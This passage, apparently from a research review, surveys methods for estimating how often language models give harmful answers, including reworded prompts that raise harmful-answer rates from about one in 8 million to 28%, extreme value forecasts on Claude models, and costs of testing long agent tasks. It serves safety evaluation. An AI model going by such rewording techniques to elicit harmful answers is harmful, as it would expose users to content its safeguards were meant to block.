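| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
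| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

This comparison may be unfair to the Markov-chain method, because the developers of a rival method chose the settings for the Markov chains. They used the same series of tilts for every event, and these tilts were weak. The first token appeared only 1.7 times as often in the samples as under the original model, and the second about six times as often. The trained copies produced each of the five tokens in at least 17% of outputs. The Markov-chain method might have found the rarer tokens with stronger tilts, although these can also make a chain more likely to get stuck.

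### From one prompt to many

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make the questions more likely to produce harmful answers. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised it from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

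The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked with fresh plain samples. In a subset of 100 questions, 11% produced at least one harmful answer in 100 samples with the original wording, and 61% did with the worst rewording.

A developer therefore needs to know how risk varies over the prompts that users will send. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

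1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded questions and reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most questions had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of questions on new subjects would be harder.

The observed shares alone also cannot predict a prompt more dangerous than any in the test set. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extends the curve using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random values behaves as their number grows.

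Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, ten above 10⁻⁵ and one above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in failure probability makes such prompts ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, a million prompts should include about one on which the model fails at least 10% of the time, which is 1,000 times the highest threshold exceeded in the test.

Jones and colleagues applied their forecasting method to Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The forecast needs no proposal or importance weights, but it does need a failure probability for each test prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of a specific harmful answer written in advance. A model can calculate this without generating any answers, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. However,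 a model that is very unlikely to use that exact wording may still be likely to give a harmful answer in other words.

Importance sampling could supply better probabilities for this kind of forecast, as Angell and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues both suggest. The forecast would still assume that the pattern in the test prompts continues and that future prompts come from the same distribution. If users discover a jailbreak that the test prompts did not include, the old curve will not account for it.

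### Long tasks

None of these four groups has demonstrated its method on a large model acting over a long task. Iterative Unalignment produced at most 50 tokens at a time, and the Markov chains produced at most 100. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for larger models in commercial use, but only for individual queries.

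In principle, the formulas extend to agents. Angell and colleagues describe how to multiply the weights over several turns of a conversation with a simulated user. If the tester leaves the user or the software environment unchanged, its probabilities cancel from the weight. The probabilities of the model's reasoning stay in the weight, even if the judge reads only the final answer, because the proposal changes them too.

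The difficulty is keeping the weights even. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and the ratio varies by only 1% per token, uneven weights multiply the number of runs needed by about 22,000. Switching back to the original model after a short stretch would avoid most of this variation, but the tester would have to know which stretch leads to the failure, and a dangerous decision may occur at a different point in every run.

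Yang and colleagues say that realistic failures are hard to test on, partly because there are no trustworthy reference probabilities for them. Suppose an agent fails on one task in a million, and each run takes 100,000 tokens. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs, or 10 trillion tokens, to estimate the failure probability with a 10% standard error. Dorman and colleagues cite a figure of about a quadrillion tokens a month for Google's Gemini models, so computing this one reference value would take about 1% of that monthly total.
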